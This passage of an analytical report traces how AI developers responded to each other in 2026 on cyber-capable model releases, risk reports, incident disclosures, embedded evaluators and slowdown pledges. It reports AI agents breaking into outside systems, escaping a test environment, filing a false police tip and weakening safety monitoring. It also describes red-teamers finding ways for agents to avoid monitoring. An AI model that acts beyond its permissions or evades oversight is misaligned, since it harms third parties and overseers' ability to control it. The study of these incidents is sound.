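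Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) resolves part of this disagreement. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, and found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The estimates are rough, with 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

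Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this area probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

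Epoch AI nonetheless concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that if they became widely available, everyone would probably have to fix security flaws much faster. Anthropic may have welcomed the publicity, but it had a real reason for caution.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI had started its own programme for security specialists, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Glasswing. Users who verified their identity got fewer refusals when doing security work. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams working on cyber defence.

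On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests, and offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI gave American and British government testers access as well.

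OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This sounds like a criticism of Glasswing, although OpenAI did not mention Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around 23 April, about 16 days after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards, verified defenders met fewer refusals, and a smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised tests of a company's defences. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not significantly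 more capable.

Anthropic withheld an entire model, including its ordinary programming ability, while OpenAI released its model and withheld some of the answers. OpenAI's approach costs a company fewer sales but depends more on safeguards that attackers can try to get around.

OpenAI may have benefited from Glasswing without paying for it. Any flaw that Anthropic's partners fixed left one fewer for criminals to exploit with GPT-5.5. But sixteen days is very little time to find flaws, fix them and get people to install the updates, and OpenAI was paying for its own defensive work. Nothing in its announcements suggests that it took fewer precautions because of Glasswing.

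By September the two companies' release policies had become more similar. OpenAI said that Astra, its next major model, had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release Astra broadly but to limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This is the closest any competitor is known to have come to copying Anthropic's restriction. But OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to Anthropic, since its own framework called for strong safeguards at that level and one of its models had recently breached Hugging Face.

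Anthropic meanwhile loosened its safeguards, updating its Fable and Mythos models so that they would divert fewer legitimate requests. In October it reorganised its access programme for security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. OpenAI's programme was running first and had offered tiers since April. But Anthropic had already promised a verification programme when it announced Glasswing, so it may not have taken the idea from OpenAI.

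### How long each model waited

| Model | Before general release | General release | Known wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class (Anthropic) | Existed by February; selected organisations from 7 April | 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 | About four months |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | About 23 April | Unknown |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Possibly "critical", according to an August report | After 1 September, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first | At least two weeks |
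| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | – | 23 October on Moonshot's own service; weights due by 4 November | Up to 12 days between the service and the weights |

These waits are not strictly comparable, because a company can test a model for months before anyone outside hears of it. OpenAI may also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before announcing it.

Google was a Glasswing partner, but its Gemini 3 Pro was much weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking. On one test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Google therefore had little reason to restrict Gemini 3 Pro in the same way. How Google releases more capable models would be a better test of Anthropic's influence.

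For almost seven weeks, from late April to 9 June, OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to customers who could not buy a Mythos-class model. Some of Anthropic's Glasswing partners also used OpenAI's models. Cisco's security chief praised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's May announcement, and Palo Alto Networks reported good results from both companies' models. Glasswing members could therefore use a competitor's models, but these examples don't show that any of them left Anthropic. It is unclear how much business OpenAI gained from the restriction.

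### Moonshot's training decision

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes its models' weights, so it can't control access to them as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Training a model to refuse requests offers little protection because, as AISI explains, anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training. Removing dangerous material from the data before training is one of the few measures left.

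Moonshot noticed that the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It traced the rise to security material in the training data and to security tasks that the model practised on. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

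| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The model still seems competitive at programming. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

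Independent results also show a large increase in hacking ability despite the removal. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored 95% on one of the testing company Artificial Analysis's security tests, up from 58% for K3. It also beat DeepSeek's model on the company's broader cybersecurity index, although DeepSeek's model had scored higher in Moonshot's test.

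Moonshot explained the removal by saying it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In Maier's account, it also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. So Moonshot used its proprietary competitors to gauge how much hacking ability it could release, but it did not present any of them as an example it was following.

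This reasoning works much like a competitor clause. If Moonshot keeps to it, each time a closed developer releases a powerful model, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable in open weights will rise a few months later. A closed developer that delays a release could then delay Moonshot's releases too, even if Moonshot doesn't think the delay was a good decision.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. That fits Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind. It also means that anyone can now download a model with roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic was restricting in the spring.

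Governments gave Moonshot other reasons to be careful. British and American government testers had examined its previous model in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and in August that model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. A week before K3.1 Pro came out, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. Moonshot probably began removing the material before that proposal, since training takes time, but it may have known about the proposal in advance.

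### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? OpenAI did on vetted access for security specialists, by two months. Anthropic did on keeping a whole model from the public because of its hacking ability.

2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? Mostly not. OpenAI argued against choosing centrally who gets access, and Altman mocked the restriction. OpenAI's limits on Astra resemble Anthropic's approach more closely, but applied only to some of the model's abilities. Moonshot's reason refers to proprietary models in general.

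3. What other causes were at work? Hacking ability improved at several companies as a by-product of better programming, so each had its own reason to act. OpenAI also had a breach to respond to, and Moonshot faced pressure from two governments.

4. What did the practice cost? Withholding a model from nearly all customers is expensive unless the company lacks the computing power to serve them. OpenAI chose a cheaper form of restriction that let it keep selling to everyone. Moonshot gave up some performance in one field and little that most customers would notice.

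5. Did the company carry it out? Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted, and customers could see for themselves that they couldn't buy it. The effect of Moonshot's removal is harder to check, because only Moonshot has the version trained without it.

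## Risk reports, incident disclosures and outside evaluators, 2026

Some developers became easier for outsiders to check during 2026. Anthropic published long assessments of the risks from its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and let outside evaluators into their companies.

### What Anthropic's risk reports contain

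A risk report, unlike a model card, assesses a company's current safeguards and the overall risk from its models, including some it has not released. Anthropic piloted the format in 2025 with a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed drafts, including an unredacted one, and asked for more evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Anthropic made such reports a policy requirement in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

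Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) acting in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards are likely, or in the worst case somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models noticing that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes they do.

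An illustration with invented numbers shows why it matters which link in the chain is doing the work:

```
               misaligned × able to cause   × safeguards = risk
                            a catastrophe     fail
Current model:     5%     ×      2%         ×    50%     = 0.05%
Later model:       5%     ×     40%         ×    50%     = 1%
```

The later model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse, but the risk is 20 times higher.

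In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report.

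In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July.

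The public and private versions of the August report also differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but readers would have taken it to mean a lower figure. They learned of the difference only because an outside evaluator had read both versions.

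Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

### Whether competitors publish an equivalent

OpenAI comes closest. It has assessed its internal training and deployment since the summer of 2026, and in November *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's use of safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular step is safe. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

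A company has to make a safety case before it takes the step the case covers, so a weak case can stop a model. Anthropic's August risk report, by contrast, assessed models as they stood in mid-July. But the public learns more from a risk report than from a safety case that stays inside the company. Outside assessors needed an agreement with OpenAI to read its safety case documentation, so at least some of it isn't public.

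OpenAI probably did not get the idea from Anthropic's reports. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) mentions that Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she co-led its safety case programme. That programme may therefore be as old as Anthropic's pilot report.

Google and Meta do not appear to have published a comparable report on all their models. But both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR got all four to accept outside scrutiny of unreleased models half a year before any of them promised to embed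 evaluators.

### Who disclosed incidents first

In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers reported a series of cases in which their models had acted on real systems without permission:

| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that Claude models got into outside systems in three hacking tests |
| 4 August | AISI reports unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests |
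| By 6 August | OpenAI and Meta have each reported an incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth case, from January |
| September | The Australian government learns that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal in June |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies |
| By 16 October | OpenAI has published 19 cases of agents misbehaving |
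| 20 October | OpenAI describes two agents that weakened its safety monitoring |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found its first four cases. An evaluation partner had built tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, led it to transcripts containing a fourth case that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

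Anthropic did not control the timing of every disclosure. In August, AISI published findings from tests in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its hacking safeguards. The model took actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

OpenAI could have influenced Anthropic. The best-known incident of the summer, the breach of Hugging Face, was OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covered the cases that brought OpenAI's total to 19, so OpenAI had already published about 15, possibly some before Anthropic's report of 9 October. Most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June. But Anthropic had been publishing incidents since July and had greatly widened its search by early September, so its October report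 seems to have continued its own work. Neither company clearly led the other. Once both had admitted to incidents, each probably found it easier to admit to more because the embarrassment was shared.

The companies were also unlikely to keep some incidents secret, because a hacked company may discover the breach and talk about it. California's narrow reporting duty apparently did not apply.

Both companies were slow to tell some of the people affected. According to Information Age, OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal about three months before the Australian government was told. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported.

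Anthropic's October disclosure had a cost beyond embarrassment. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The pledges of 12 September

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September, along with proposals for slowing AI development, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer should admit a team of them. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place among a bank's staff. Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

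Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the day of Anthropic's pledge, and borrowed Anthropic's wording in promising evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions Anthropic's move but also the alarm that followed the Hugging Face breach.

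### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

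- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The third layer is much weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier. An auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company provides could satisfy it. The accord also creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

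The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The dates are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

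### What the two companies delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October, about a month after its pledge, that a METR team had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about two months after its own pledge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
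| Access | Workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, data and staff, agreed separately with each organisation |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in the words of the pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
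| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish reports; OpenAI can request redactions and bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models |

#### Anthropic

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before the new terms applied, when Anthropic still had a right of veto. Anthropic did not use it or request any redactions.

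Under the new terms, the evaluators saw far more evidence but could publish little of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The redactions are partly a result of deeper access, because material that is already nearly public needs little redaction.

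Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is both a safety reason and a commercial one, since a developer that learns how its rival is speeding up may speed up too. Readers can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

This worries Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026), who thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on how to keep them, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests heavily on judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to challenge it. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the redacted evidence, which supports Cotra's point.

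Gyges objects to the choice of METR as evaluator. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountancy rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR also devised the kind of safety policy that Anthropic follows. These are good reasons for Anthropic to use several evaluators, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But METR's reviews criticised Anthropic's arguments both before and after it began working inside the company, so the ties have not obviously made it lenient. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss METR in a way that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

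#### OpenAI

OpenAI divided the work into separate projects, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them or their successors. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for bad behaviour that OpenAI missed, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

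Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it described the terms with unusual candour in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will see at least one internal-only model, though it wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The agreement prevents it from publishing any results on such models, even if they turn out to be the most worrying. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

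Rules on talking to staff also restrict Apollo Research. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If the engineer approached Apollo and is not on a pre-approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which an engineer with a complaint about OpenAI might not want.

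These terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its contracts required written approval. According to Apollo Research, OpenAI can now ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for redactions "simply because a finding is unfavorable".

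Less formal access had already produced results at OpenAI. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested the company's monitoring for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. This suggests that a short, well-chosen project can achieve a lot without permanent access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

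### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the four organisations good choices, but concludes that it "does not meet Altman's commitment" to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's promise. To him, this looks like a retreat to the weaker of the two commitments, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

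Others agreed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He knows how such work is done, but OpenAI had fired him in October along with Wang and Balesni, so he is hardly neutral. After their dismissal, the three warned OpenAI's oversight bodies that staff had become afraid to work closely with outside experts.

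OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In these replies, OpenAI did not dispute the main criticism, that assessors have much narrower access than employees. No one can fairly judge what the programme achieves until the assessors report. Transluce does not start until December, and Apollo Research has until about March.

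The shortfall resembles the pattern in the worked model at the start, where a competitor copies the safety work that outsiders can see and does less of the rest. Here, though, outsiders noticed within days because Transluce and Apollo Research had insisted on the right to publish their terms.

### Anthropic, the incidents or the White House

The summer's incidents made outside scrutiny an urgent question for the whole industry. Cotra attributes the debate about evaluators to those incidents and to accelerating AI progress. The incidents had already led OpenAI to bring in METR for the Hugging Face investigation, so OpenAI would probably have used outside evaluators more in late 2026 whatever Anthropic did.

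Altman promised employee-like access on the same day that Anthropic did, and incidents in June and July do not explain both the content and the timing of his promise. This is the clearest example so far of a competitor responding directly to Anthropic's lead, but two months later OpenAI delivered much less than Altman had promised.

Anything the other four signatories do is due to the White House. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have matched Anthropic's pledge in September, and they committed to an external auditor only through the accord. Amodei writes in his November essay that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", which is a fairly modest claim. Anthropic may have influenced the accord, which came less than three weeks after its pledge. But large companies also ordinarily oversee their finances through internal controls, an internal audit team, an external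 auditor and a board committee, and the passage about hacking plainly reflects the summer's incidents.

The accord extended outside scrutiny to more companies, but it also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's promise. Without the accord, OpenAI would have had to measure its programme against that promise or explain why it wasn't.

### The five tests applied

1. Who moved first? Anthropic did on regular risk reports and, by less than a day, on promising embedded evaluators. Neither it nor OpenAI clearly led on disclosing incidents. METR had assessed models inside four companies before any of the pledges.

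2. Does the content, or the competitor's stated reasons, point to the leader? Altman's promise does, through its wording and its date. OpenAI's announcement in November points to the White House instead, and its safety cases seem to owe more to work at AISI.

3. What other causes were at work? The incidents affected every developer at once, and the White House asked six companies for the same thing. Both are strong alternative explanations for everything except Altman's promise.

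4. What did the practice cost? A promise made on social media costs almost nothing. Real access is expensive in a different way from computing power, because it exposes trade secrets and mistakes. OpenAI restricted exactly the parts that would expose most: casual conversations, internal messages and results on unreleased models.

5. Did the company carry it out? Anthropic largely did, although its redactions keep most of the key evidence from the public. OpenAI did so in part. For Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the first check is whether they have hired an auditor by 31 December, and whom they choose.

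## Pledges to slow development, 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers began to argue for slower progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training. Unlike working with an outside evaluator, this necessarily slows a company down. It requires the most sacrifice of the nine practices, and free riding should be strongest here, because every week one company waits gives its competitors a week to catch up or pull ahead.

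### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and wanted the industry to be able to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later and listed Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. These employees put the same pressure on several companies at once, whereas Amodei's recruitment channel depends on one company setting an example.

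OpenAI had already paused some of its model training by then. Sam Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced another pause, which would last two weeks and apply only to some of its reinforcement learning. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Companies had no formal agreement to slow down at that point, as Siegler pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026).

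On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on OpenAI's calls for a slowdown. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later, shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity.

Amodei wrote that preventing harm was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

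ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be the hardest. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He thought a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

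Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with Amodei, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). None of the three announced a slower schedule that weekend.

### Company talks and antitrust law

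The companies had started talking before Amodei's essay. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The other two companies did not immediately comment.

Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking American antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to grant a waiver. Lehane said OpenAI didn't need one to coordinate on safety, and Altman said the company didn't have to wait for one.

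The two positions may be compatible, since they could be about different kinds of coordination. If OpenAI tells Google how one of its agents escaped from a test, both companies become safer and neither sells less. If they agree that neither will train a larger model before March, customers get a worse product than competition would have given them. The second agreement is much more likely to need an exemption.

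Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It was reportedly part of the annual defence bill by mid-September. As described, it would not protect an agreement on the pace of development, so the main legal obstacle to slowing down together would remain. President Trump was also hostile at the time and called existential fears about AI "a hoax".

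In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed (The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*). No joint agreement to slow down appears to have followed.

### What each company bound itself to

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got unauthorised access to the internet. The company later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

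On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he could extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that this prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next one. The wait matters more if new models arrive faster, since it takes up about 8% of a six-month cycle but almost half of a one-month cycle. Researchers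 can still continue their work with the previous model during those two weeks.

Later that day Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles for the industry. The first would place "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the second would require a developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

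| | What the company did or promised | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay pretraining until at least January; wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capability research; move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security | A legal waiting period of 60 days or more; a block on training or deploying models past certain thresholds without better safeguards; agreements with China |
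| OpenAI | Several temporary pauses, all finished; publication of its perplexity scores | Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards at each threshold |
| Google DeepMind | No known pause or delay | A standards body that tests frontier models, which Hassabis proposed in July |
| xAI | No known pause or delay | Musk supported slowing down |

Anthropic set dates for its promises, but no outside body enforces them. Amodei calls them "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise over time. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that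 broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI's post was at least partly independent of Amodei's. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a separate essay, and Pachocki had proposed shared limits the week before. Pachocki wanted companies to compare their progress using perplexity, a form of the text-prediction measure that OpenAI published that month. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, responded positively but warned that companies could game the measure, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (Newsroom America, 2026). He also worried that it would push companies towards post-training, the later stages of training. A company could then stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better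 at hacking or research.

### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

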